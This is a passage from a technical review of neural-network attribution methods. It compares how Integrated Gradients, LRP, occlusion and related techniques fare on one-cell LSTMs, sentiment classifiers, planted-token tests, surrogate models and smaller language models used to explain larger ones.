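Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing them. A compressed sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy, but it encoded the target positions differently from the original program, so the program no longer described it exactly. The researchers recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

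*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. The training rewarded each new network for reacting to interchange interventions as the compiled one did, and penalised any influence from components with no counterpart in the program. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained transformers, but the mechanism is still known at the level of attention heads and MLPs.

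Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to test methods that identify which connections between components matter. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient, did poorly. A version that averages gradients as IG does performed about as well as ACDC, which measures the effects by changing the connections. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks and suspect this was because the networks had been trained to perfection. *Beyond Patching* (2026) similarly cites flat stretches of the loss as the reason for using the averaged version.

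Vanishing gradients therefore occur in trained networks as well as in those with weights set by hand. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) in effect reports them for ordinary training too, since estimates from attribution patching were negatively correlated with the measured effects once training had converged. Its remedy is to apply IG to the components. These results support Hao's finding that IG withstands saturation better than a single gradient, but because they all concern internal components, they don't show that IG divides credit correctly among the words of an input.

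## Do results on a one-cell LSTM hold for an ordinary LSTM?

If a task is simple enough, the correct attributions can be obvious in advance even when a network learns its weights from data instead of having them set by hand. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to add or subtract two numbers, and compared the attributions with the numbers. They also ran a word-removal test on an ordinary LSTM that classifies film reviews. Signal-take-all LRP, the rule that gives gates no relevance, did well in both experiments. Occlusion and contextual decomposition failed on the small network's subtraction task but did well on the film-review test.

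### Arithmetic with one memory cell

Each step of the input is a pair of numbers. A short sequence might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second entry | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Only the first entries count, and the second are distractors, so the network has to output 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. Older versions of this task use separate markers to indicate the relevant steps, but it is unclear how much attribution a marker should receive. Without markers, the correct attributions for subtraction are 0.9 at step 2, −0.6 at step 5 and zero elsewhere.

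The cell input and the three gates each have two weights for the pair, one weight for the previous output, and a bias. That makes 16 parameters, and the output layer adds one more.

Addition doesn't depend on order, so the network only has to sum the first entries. In subtraction, swapping 0.9 and 0.6 changes the answer from 0.3 to −0.3, so the network has to register that the second number came after another. Its only cell has to hold this along with the first number's value.

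Arras and colleagues trained the networks on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The numbers had absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and could be positive or negative for addition but only positive for subtraction. For each task they collected 50 networks with a mean squared error below 0.0001 on validation data. About half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached this threshold. Excluding the other networks makes sense, because a network that can't subtract has no obvious correct attribution.

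The main measure is the correlation between each relevant number and its attribution. It should be 100%, or −100% for the number the network subtracts. A second measure is the share of all attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on the two relevant steps. A method that spread attribution evenly would score about 15%.

On addition, Gradient × Input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and signal-take-all LRP all reached correlations above 99.9%. The averages for subtraction were:

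| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |
| LRP, half each | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, absolute | 1.2% | −23.0% | 15.1% |
| LRP, proportional | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |

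Arras and colleagues also measured how far the sum of the two attributions was from the network's output. For the two successful methods, the mean squared difference was below 0.001. For the others it was 0.04 to 0.05, which is no better than assigning both numbers an attribution of zero, because the average squared output is about 0.04.

Gradient × Input was almost certain to pass this test, so its success is weak evidence that it can handle gates in general. If a network accurately computes $n_a - n_b$ over the whole range of inputs, its derivative must be close to 1 for the first number, −1 for the second and 0 for the distractors, whatever happens inside the network. Multiplying by the inputs then gives $n_a$, $-n_b$ and 0. (In theory, a tiny error in the output could hide a large error in the derivative, but this is unlikely in a smooth network with 17 parameters.) The task also rules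 out the kind of saturation that makes plain derivatives fail, because the output has to change in proportion to both numbers.

### Removing words from film reviews

The ordinary network was a bidirectional LSTM with a hidden layer of size 60. It sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. Its accuracy was 82.9% when the only classes were positive and negative.

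In the ablation test, Arras and colleagues removed up to three words per sentence, taking the highest-rated words from correctly classified sentences and the lowest-rated from misclassified ones. They scaled the average change in accuracy so that random removal scored 0 and occlusion based on predicted probabilities scored 100.

| Method | Subtraction | Correctly classified sentences | Misclassified sentences |
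|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | not applicable | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, all to the signal | passed | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (score) | failed | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | failed | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × Input | passed | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, proportional | failed | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | failed | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | failed | −3 | 3 |

The one-cell networks predicted the results for LRP well. The rule that passed the subtraction test did far better than the other three on film reviews. But the predictions were wrong for occlusion and contextual decomposition, and Gradient × Input did much worse than two methods it had beaten at subtraction.

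The figures for misclassified sentences are lower partly because most methods explain the raw score of the true class. A word can raise that score while raising a rival class's score even more. Probabilities reflect this because they depend on all five classes. Score-based occlusion drops to 50 because it ignores the other classes, so LRP's 49 doesn't mean that LRP divided the score badly.

### Why do the rankings differ?

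Occlusion's built-in advantage in word-removal tests can't explain the result for contextual decomposition, which scores 92 without removing anything.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed at subtraction because the networks had always received two relevant numbers in training, and occlusion removed one. Setting a step to zero also produces the pair (0, 0), which never occurs in the training data. This happens even when the step held only a distractor, which may be why three quarters of occlusion's attributions fell on irrelevant steps.

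An unfamiliar input can weaken the correlation. Suppose that when the second number is missing, the network outputs some constant $k$ regardless of the first number. Occlusion then gives the second number a score of $n_a - n_b - k$. Because this score also varies with $n_a$, its correlation with $n_b$ is only $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or −71%. The measured average was −69%, although the correlation varied a lot between networks and other behaviour could produce the same average. Occlusion would still correctly measure the effect of zeroing the number, as it did on Hao's finite-state network, but that effect is different from the number's contribution to a normal subtraction.

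A film review with a word missing is much closer to what a classifier normally receives. Word order also matters less in classifying a review's sentiment. When Murdoch and colleagues tested this task, a logistic regression that ignored word order reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for their LSTM. In this respect the task resembles addition, on which occlusion and contextual decomposition were nearly perfect.

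Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make contextual decomposition's way of splitting activation functions inaccurate. The method's definition of a contribution may also cause errors. In a subtraction, the second number counts negatively only because another number came first. Contextual decomposition treats such an effect as an interaction and credits it to neither number. The individual words of a review often carry sentiment on their own, so the method leaves out less of their effect.

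Occlusion probably doesn't fail just because a task depends on the order of the inputs. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, trained a 50-unit LSTM to predict from the beginning of a sentence whether its verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the network must rely on "link", not "editor". They counted how often each method gave the subject the highest attribution when the prediction was correct. The rate was 86% for both occlusion and signal-take-all LRP, and 73% for Gradient × Input. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have given 66%, so many of the sentences were easy. Still, occlusion had no built-in advantage in this test and did as well as LRP. The unfamiliar inputs therefore explain its failure at subtraction better than the need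 for order does.

Gradient × Input probably did worse on film reviews because the score isn't a linear function of the embeddings. Without that linearity, multiplying the derivative by the input can give the wrong attribution even when the prediction is accurate.

### More memory cells

The arithmetic networks differ from ordinary LSTMs in both task and size. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that signal-take-all LRP gave worse results on the arithmetic tasks when they changed only the size, by adding memory cells, but they give no figures. They suggest this is because the larger networks may also use gates to store the values of the numbers.

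For example, suppose a cell input stays close to 1 whatever the number $n$ is, and the input gate is $\sigma(4n - 3)$. As $n$ goes from 0.5 to 1, the gate opens almost linearly from 0.27 to 0.73, so the amount written into the cell increases with $n$. Signal-take-all assigns all the relevance to the cell input, which doesn't depend on $n$, so the number receives none. At $n = 0.75$ the gate's derivative is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, so Gradient × Input gives the number a relevance of 0.75, equal to its value.

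A gate is never negative, so it can't easily represent a number that may have either sign. Arras and colleagues note that gates can also take over storing the numbers in an addition task if all the numbers are positive. In the tasks they chose, a one-cell network has to process the numbers through its cell input, the route that the signal-take-all rule follows. The rule's near-perfect results therefore depend partly on the design of the test.

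Signal-take-all reached 97 on the sentiment LSTM, even though that network had far more than one cell. Perhaps its gates modify the content of other words more than they store content themselves. Or they may store some, and the ablation test may be too coarse to detect the loss. Removing three words tests only whether the most important words rank first, so attributions that are all too small by a similar factor would pass. They would score worse on the arithmetic test, which also compares their sum with the output.

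Arras and colleagues propose either adapting the LSTM so that its gates can't store values or using a different rule for products. They tried both in the Moneybag game, where the Moneybag was identified with equal splitting but not with signal-take-all.

### Is passing the arithmetic test necessary?

Arras and colleagues say that passing their arithmetic test is necessary but not sufficient. The later chapter is slightly more cautious and calls a method that fails on the smallest possible LSTM "generally a less suited method".

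Gradient × Input supports the "not sufficient" part, since it passed the test and then did only moderately well on film reviews. The "necessary" part depends on what the attribution is for. The chapter distinguishes selectivity, which is whether a method finds the most influential inputs, from fidelity, which is whether the sizes of its attributions are right. Word removal tests selectivity, and the arithmetic tasks test fidelity. Someone who wants to find the three words that matter most to a sentiment classifier therefore has little reason to reject occlusion because of the subtraction results. Those results matter more if the attribution will be read as an amount, but occlusion may have failed there because it gave the arithmetic network inputs much less like its training data than shortened reviews are like the classifier's.

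The verdict also depends on the choice of small network. On Hao's counting LSTM, which also has one cell, Gradient × Input and occlusion gave sensible results, while LRP assigned zero to some letters that mattered. If a method had to pass both tests, signal-take-all LRP would also be ruled out. Of the methods subjected to both tests, only Gradient × Input would remain, and it did clearly worse on film reviews than the methods that were ruled out.

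Rules that fail on a small LSTM can also be useful in another architecture. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to apply LRP to transformers. One holds the attention weights constant, which is the signal-take-all rule. The other, AttnLRP, splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values they multiply, so some of it can flow back to the queries and keys. They report that AttnLRP did better than the constant-weight version in an earlier comparison. On LSTMs, equal splitting had failed both the arithmetic test and the film-review test. AttnLRP also uses a special rule for the softmax, so its success isn't due to equal splitting alone. Still, choosing rules by testing them on a one-cell LSTM would have excluded equal splitting, which is one of AttnLRP's main components.

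### Integrated Gradients in the 2018 comparisons

Neither experiment tested Integrated Gradients (IG), and its performance on subtraction is hard to predict from the one-cell results. From a zero baseline, at least the first half of the path consists of numbers below 0.5, which the networks never received in training. Completeness would hold, but the split between the two numbers and the distractors would depend on how the networks respond to those unfamiliar inputs.

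Arras and colleagues left IG out because it had done worse than contextual decomposition in experiments by Murdoch and colleagues, and worse than LRP in experiments by Poerner and colleagues. The results from Murdoch and colleagues partly support this decision. IG did badly at separating positive from negative phrases. But when they compared word attributions with a logistic regression on film reviews, IG's correlation was close to that of contextual decomposition and far above those of occlusion (0.51) and Gradient × Input (0.38). Arras and colleagues criticise both of these tests elsewhere in their paper.

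The comparison with LRP is more substantial. Poerner and colleagues joined ten sentences from different documents and let a network classify the result. An attribution method scored a hit if its highest-rated word came from a document of the predicted class. They also used newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words, along with the verb task described above. IG used a zero baseline and 50 steps, and LRP gave gates no relevance. For the LSTMs, the proportions of hits were:

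| Test | Random word | Gradient × Input | IG | Occlusion | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Yelp reviews | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mixed newsgroup posts | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Newsgroup posts with marked words | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Subject of the verb | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

LRP beat IG in all four tests, and IG beat Gradient × Input, though only by 0.01 on the mixed newsgroup posts. Poerner and colleagues had expected a larger gain there because they thought saturated cells caused the poor results of plain gradients. They suggest that IG may need more steps, so part of LRP's lead may come from an inaccurate approximation of IG's integral. Applying IG to the predicted probability instead of the score raised its result on the marked posts from 0.21 to 0.40 but lowered it on the verb task from 0.78 to 0.68.

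The test that uses marked posts is the least reliable of the four, because a network may use words that people wouldn't mark. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears mostly in posts about electronics, so a classifier can reasonably learn to rely on it, but the annotator didn't mark it.

Attribution methods can rank differently even on ordinary LSTMs trained for the same kind of task. Poerner and colleagues point to a word-removal test by Ancona and colleagues on another sentiment LSTM, in which occlusion and gradients multiplied by the input tied for first place and LRP did worse. Arras and colleagues reject the LRP result because that version used ordinary derivatives at the gates and so didn't conserve relevance. Their objection doesn't explain why gradients matched occlusion on that LSTM but fell well short of it on their own, and no one could have predicted both results from the one-cell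 networks.

Arras, Puri and colleagues excluded IG again in their 2025 study of transformers, this time for a practical reason. IG's results depend on the baseline and the number of steps, and users have no criterion for choosing these settings when the correct attributions are unknown.

### Known answers in an ordinary classifier

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, warn that findings from fully artificial data or from networks like Hao's may not hold for real datasets. They instead plant a known rule in an ordinary classifier. In one version, they insert two invented tokens into real texts such as film reviews, and the order of the tokens determines the label. As in subtraction, neither token is enough on its own. They also insert only one invented token into some texts without changing the label, to keep the network from treating every text with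 an invented token as a special case.

They then check that the classifier has learned the rule. Across their datasets and rules, bidirectional LSTMs trained this way correctly labelled at least 99.8% of the texts with planted tokens, while networks trained only on the original data were right half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Because the network has learned the rule, the two invented tokens should receive the two highest attributions. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the network is still an ordinary sentiment classifier in performance as well as size.

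Bastings and colleagues tested Gradient × Input, IG and other methods on these LSTMs and on BERT, a transformer. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT. Choices such as which baseline to use, or whether to explain the score or the probability, could change the result considerably. But the correct answer is known only for texts with planted tokens, and an invented token that always follows a strict rule is a much clearer signal than most words in a real review.

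## Do networks with the same outputs have the same attributions?

The correct attributions are known only for texts that contain the invented tokens Bastings and colleagues planted. For other texts, a researcher who explains a network through a surrogate can at least check that the two produce the same outputs. If their outputs match on every possible input, implementation invariance guarantees that their Integrated Gradients (IG) attributions are identical. But a check covers only the collected inputs and usually finds that the outputs are only approximately equal, so the attributions can still be completely different.

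### Equal outputs, opposite attributions

Suppose that in a collection of news reports, "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a report contains "Hong" and 0 if it doesn't, and define $x_2$ the same way for "Kong". The networks $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ give the same output on every report, because the two inputs are always equal. But for a report that contains both words, with a zero baseline, IG, Gradient × Input and occlusion all attribute the whole score of 1 to "Hong" in $f$ and to "Kong" in $g$.

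The path of IG is the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, where $x_1 = x_2$, so $f$ and $g$ have the same outputs all along it and comparing those outputs wouldn't reveal the difference. Their partial derivatives can still differ on the line, because a partial derivative measures how the output changes when one input changes alone, and any such change leaves the line. The two networks give different outputs for a text about King Kong, but the collection has no such text.

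More reports of the same kind don't help, because someone who trains a surrogate on the outputs of $f$ could obtain $g$, or any mixture $a x_1 + (1 - a) x_2$, and all of these fit the data perfectly. With $a = 3$, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and −2.

Now suppose that two networks never differ by more than 0.01 on any input at all. Let $f$ be any network with two inputs, and let

$$g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, x_2) + 0.01 \sin\big(100\,(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

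The factors 0.01 and 100 cancel in the derivatives of the added term, leaving $\cos(100(x_1 - x_2))$ for $x_1$ and its negative for $x_2$. On the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is 0, so the cosine is 1. The added term therefore shifts the IG attributions by $+1$ and $-1$. If $f$ has a score of 1 and attributions of 0.5 and 0.5, then $g$ also has a score of 1, but its attributions are 1.5 and −0.5.

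Requiring closer outputs doesn't change this. Adding $\epsilon \sin((x_1 - x_2)/\epsilon)$ changes the output by at most $\epsilon$ but still shifts the attributions by $+1$ and $-1$. A limit on the output error, however strict, therefore doesn't limit the error of an individual IG or Gradient × Input attribution.

Occlusion is more robust. To score $x_1$, it compares the outputs at $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the added term changes this difference by only about 0.005. If two networks differ by at most $\epsilon$ both on a text and on the same text without one word, their occlusion scores for that word differ by at most $2\epsilon$. The same bound holds for the Shapley value, an average of such differences, if the networks also differ by at most $\epsilon$ on all the shortened texts. The "Hong Kong" example doesn't meet this condition, since $f$ and $g$ differ by 1 when one of the words is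 missing.

### What would make IG attributions agree?

Write $d = g - f$ for the difference between the networks. IG is linear, so the change in an attribution is the attribution of the difference, $\text{IG}_i(g) - \text{IG}_i(f) = \text{IG}_i(d)$. Completeness then gives

$$\sum_i \big(\text{IG}_i(g) - \text{IG}_i(f)\big) = d(x) - d(x')$$

If the outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ at the input and at the baseline, the sums of the attributions differ by at most $2\epsilon$. This doesn't limit how much the individual attributions differ. In the sine example, the sum doesn't change because the errors of $+1$ and $-1$ cancel.

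To limit the individual errors, we need the gradients to be close along the path:

$$\big|\text{IG}_i(g) - \text{IG}_i(f)\big| \le |x_i - x_i'| \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) \right| d\alpha$$

For example, if the two partial derivatives never differ by more than 0.05 on the path and the input moves from 0 to 2, the attributions differ by at most 0.1. For a whole word, the attributions differ by at most the distance its embedding moves multiplied by the average length of the difference between the two gradients.

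Close gradients are sufficient for close IG attributions but not necessary, because gradient differences of opposite sign can cancel along the path. Adding $0.01 \sin(100 x_1)$ to a network changes the derivative by up to 1 but changes the IG attribution at $x_1 = 1$ by only about 0.005. Hao's counter networks with different input factors also have nearly identical exact IG attributions, although their gradients near the baseline are very different.

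Similar outputs do imply similar gradients if the difference between the networks is smooth. Suppose $|d|$ is at most $\epsilon$ and its second derivative with respect to $x_i$ is at most $M$ in size, both at points on the path and at points reached by moving $x_i$ a distance $h$ either way. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$\left| \frac{\partial d}{\partial x_i} \right| \le \frac{\epsilon}{h} + \frac{hM}{2}$$

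The right side is smallest at $h = \sqrt{2\epsilon / M}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \epsilon M}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the derivatives differ by at most 0.14. The sine term has $M = 100$, so the bound rises to 1.41, and the actual difference is 1.

The condition is hard to verify for a language network because it concerns embeddings shrunk towards the baseline and then shifted in one dimension, which don't correspond to any words. ReLU networks also have kinks where the second derivative doesn't exist.

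A more direct approach is to train the surrogate on gradients as well as outputs. At a random point $p$ on the path, the training objective would be

$$\big(g(p) - f(p)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \left( \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(p) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(p) \right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gradients. In the "Hong Kong" example, the second term would rule out $g = x_2$ immediately, because its derivatives are 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. This requires access to the original's gradients, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface don't provide. A surrogate that matches the gradients on its training texts could also still fail to match them on new ones.

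### Surrogates trained on outputs alone

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, trained a surrogate for DR-CAML, a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The surrogate consists of 8,922 linear regressions, one for each code. Each regression learns to reproduce DR-CAML's log-probability for its code using only the words in the summary, regardless of their order. Its weights serve as the explanation.

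Wood-Doughty and colleagues judged faithfulness by comparing outputs on held-out summaries, and would call the surrogate "perfectly faithful" if its outputs there were identical to DR-CAML's. The correlation between the two models' outputs was 0.79, compared with −0.20 for a linear model trained directly on the true codes. So the surrogate imitates DR-CAML much better than an independent model of the same kind.

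The "Hong Kong" example shows why this doesn't establish which words DR-CAML relies on. Medical notes contain many fixed phrases, such as "atrial fibrillation". If the two words always occur together, the outputs are the same however the weight is divided between them. The regressions' penalty on the sum of the absolute weights doesn't help, because it is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5.

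Wood-Doughty and colleagues also suggest replacing DR-CAML with the surrogate where explanations matter more than accuracy, which would make the ambiguity irrelevant. On one measure of how well a model ranks summaries for each true code, the surrogate scored 0.901 and DR-CAML 0.906. The surrogate did much worse at yes-or-no decisions, partly because its outputs aren't proper probabilities.

A more recent surrogate imitates language models when only their text is available. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to score how well a response fits a prompt. The network learns to score the language model's own responses higher than those of people or other models, and real prompt-response pairs higher than mismatched ones. A smaller network then learns to select prompt sentences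 so that the selected ones fit a given sentence of the response well and the rest fit it badly.

When two prompt sentences always occur together in the real pairs, their effects are as hard to separate as those of "Hong" and "Kong". Rezaee and colleagues therefore call their method observational attribution and make no causal claim. To reduce the problem, they add an optional step in which they periodically send the language model prompts with some sentences removed and train the surrogate on the new responses. These responses show what the model does when one of the two sentences is missing. They found the step unnecessary on standard benchmarks but useful for large-scale deployment.

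### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

An attribution for an ordinary text depends on how the network handles unusual inputs, because occlusion removes a word and IG shrinks all the embeddings. A surrogate that matches the original only on ordinary texts may therefore give the wrong attributions even for those texts. Friedman and colleagues tested how far agreement on familiar inputs extends to unfamiliar ones, though they did not compute attributions.

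The bracket-predicting transformers had two layers, each with one attention head. The training data was 200,000 strings from a Dyck language with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, and the test was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. The transformers' internal workings resembled a known handwritten algorithm, in which the first layer calculates how many brackets are open at each position and the second uses this depth to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

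Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They collected the queries and keys for 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these vectors vary most. The copy keeps only the components along the first few directions.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the same queries and keys into groups of similar vectors. The copy replaces each vector with the centre of its group.
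- **One-hot attention.** The copy puts all attention on the single best-matching position. This change requires no data.

They then compared each copy with the original on strings that differed more and more from the training data.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Copies with fewer dimensions or clusters | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | perfect | nearly 100% the same predictions with 4 of 32 dimensions | close match |
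| New bracket patterns | almost perfect | considerable deviations | close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | considerable deviations | slightly more accurate than the original |

Their analysis of the errors suggests that the reduced copies keep coarse information and lose fine detail. One prominent direction in the queries and keys encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which is useful because a closing bracket and its partner always have the same parity. When a copy attends to the wrong position on new patterns, that position is typically an even number of positions away from the right one, so the copy has kept the parity but represents the depth less precisely than the original does.

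On deeply nested strings, a copy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. At shallower depths, the two made similar mistakes, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. The copy can therefore explain some of the original's errors within the range of its training data, but not its behaviour beyond that range.

This may be because singular value decomposition keeps the directions that vary most in the sample, and a direction that matters mainly at depth 12 varies little in strings at most ten levels deep. Including deeper strings in the sample might narrow the gap. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a network can also represent an important feature weakly, so that the feature accounts for little of the variation in any sample.

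One-hot attention has the opposite fault. On deeper strings, the original network sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but still makes the wrong prediction, because too much attention goes to other brackets. In the one-hot copy, those other brackets contribute nothing through this attention head, so the copy gets some of these cases right. An attribution computed on the copy would therefore miss the cause of the original's error.

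### Predicting computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on a more practical task, predicting the next character of a computer program. They trained four-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then reduced the queries and keys of one head at a time and counted how often the altered copy predicted the same character as the original, among characters the original had predicted correctly.

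The copies matched the original more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of reduction. But they matched it about equally well on Java functions with deeper nesting, where the bracket experiment would lead us to expect a gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context also indicate which bracket comes next, so a damaged head matters less.

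The gap between Java and the other languages was small for spaces and for keywords such as "return", which depend mostly on nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. One head stood out on repeated names, where the copy with 16 of that head's 64 dimensions left agreed with the original on 75% of characters in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages. This head appears to be a copying head like those behind the "Aunt Sally" prediction.

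The simplified heads deviated most when the prediction depended on one particular earlier word, which is also when an attribution is most informative. When many nearby characters support the same prediction, it matters little whether the surrogate uses exactly the same ones.

The gap was small or absent in a third task, where transformers translated commands such as "turn thrice" into a series of actions. Simplified copies were as faithful on a verb in new combinations as on familiar commands, and only slightly less faithful on sequences longer than those in training. All these models were small, and each copy simplified only one component. Simplifying several components at once could cause larger deviations.

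### Different rules from the same training data

A surrogate trained from scratch can differ from the original even more than a simplified copy does. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings with one type of bracket. Valid strings in the training data satisfied two rules, and invalid strings violated both. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires that no bracket closes before it opens.

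All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. One group of models called nearly all such strings valid, consistent with the counting rule, while another rejected most of them, consistent with the nesting rule. A small third group used only the first symbol, a shortcut these models didn't use on familiar strings. The number of layers, the penalty on large weights and the random starting point influenced which rule a model learned.

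The difference can also affect attributions on familiar strings. Every model should classify "()()" as valid. Swapping the first two brackets gives ")(()", which is still valid under the counting rule but not under the nesting rule. Measured by this swap, the order of the two brackets has no importance in a counting model, but it determines the classification in a nesting model. Yet both models give the same output for the original string and for every string in the training data.

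Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns on familiar strings. Some heads attended differently to positions where more brackets had closed than opened, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. But disabling the heads showed that some of them worked against that rule, so they indicated what the model had learned without implementing it. The effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was also only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. A component's measured importance may therefore not carry over to new inputs, even within the same network.

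*Position* (2026), a paper on using the training process to understand AI models, proposes testing an explanation on new data where the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. For the news classifier, these data would be texts that contain "Kong" without "Hong", and for the bracket models, strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. Researchers can design such a test only if they have already thought of the competing explanation.

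### Borrowing attributions from another language model

Attributions from a small language model can approximate those of a larger one well, though this isn't guaranteed. Researchers have tried using the smaller model mainly to save money, since removing each sentence of a long prompt in turn requires many runs of an expensive model.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, studied questions that a model answers with the help of several documents. They define the importance of a passage $s_i$ by occlusion:

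$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \text{ without } s_i)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $C$ the collection of documents and $R$ the large model's answer. The small model only calculates how likely $R$ is with and without each passage. It doesn't write its own answer, which avoids comparing explanations of two different answers.

The large model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the small ones were Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The small models' attributions correlated highly with the large model's. When the researchers used a small model to discard half of the passages, the remaining half still contained 90% of the important ones, compared with 50% for a random half. The large model could then score only those remaining passages, which corrects the small model's errors except for important passages it discarded. Together with other shortcuts, such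 methods made attribution up to 300 times faster.

Models from the same family share an architecture and much of their training, so this is a favourable case. Chlenski and colleagues found a looser relationship among eleven language models, whose answers correlated more closely than the effects of removing sentences did. High accuracy doesn't seem to be essential for models to respond similarly to changes. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), a study of how training data affects models of different sizes, found that small models' predictions can correlate highly with those of large ones even on tasks where the small models do no better than guessing. The study examined changes to training data, not to the words of a prompt, but it suggests that a small model can react to a change much as a large one does even when its answers are poor.

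Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, tested whether attributions computed on one company's model can explain another's, using Qwen 2.5 and other models to explain OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that need no gradients. Each method removes random sets of words from a text, 1,000 times in these experiments, and records the model's answers. It then fits a linear model that predicts the answer from which words are present, and the weights of that linear model are the attributions. Explaining 50 long prompts this way takes 50,000 queries to GPT-4o and can cost more than $100.

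The main result is that explanations from Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters achieved over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations. Fidelity here has a specific meaning. The researchers fit the linear model to the small model's answers, then count how often it predicts GPT-4o's answers on texts with words removed:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr\big[\text{linear model's answer for } z = \text{GPT-4o's answer for } z\big]$$

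where $z$ is a random shortened version of the text. The 90% is a ratio of two such scores. It doesn't mean that 90% of the attributions were the same. The fidelities for predicting GPT-4o with LIME were:

| Source of the explanation | Film-review sentences | Chemistry questions | Chemistry questions where both models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 26.4% | 49.5% | 69.4% |
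| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 80.9% | 54.7% | 67.8% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 86.1% | 57.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 89.3% | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 86.3% | 64.6% | 73.8% |

On film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter model's explanations predicted GPT-4o's answers almost as well as that model's own (91.3%), but they were much less reliable on chemistry questions.

The film-review figures look better than they are. The smallest model scored 26.4%, far worse than guessing between "positive" and "negative". Its explanations predicted its own answers 98.8% of the time, and LIME and Kernel SHAP led to almost exactly the same score for GPT-4o. The most likely reason is that the smallest model gives nearly every text the same label, whichever words remain. If so, a linear model that ignored the words and always gave the opposite label would have a fidelity of about 74%. A score of 89.3% is clearly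 better, but the baseline is 74%, not zero or 50%.

Even perfect fidelity wouldn't guarantee the same attributions. Consider two linear models for a text with two important words, where a positive total means "positive":

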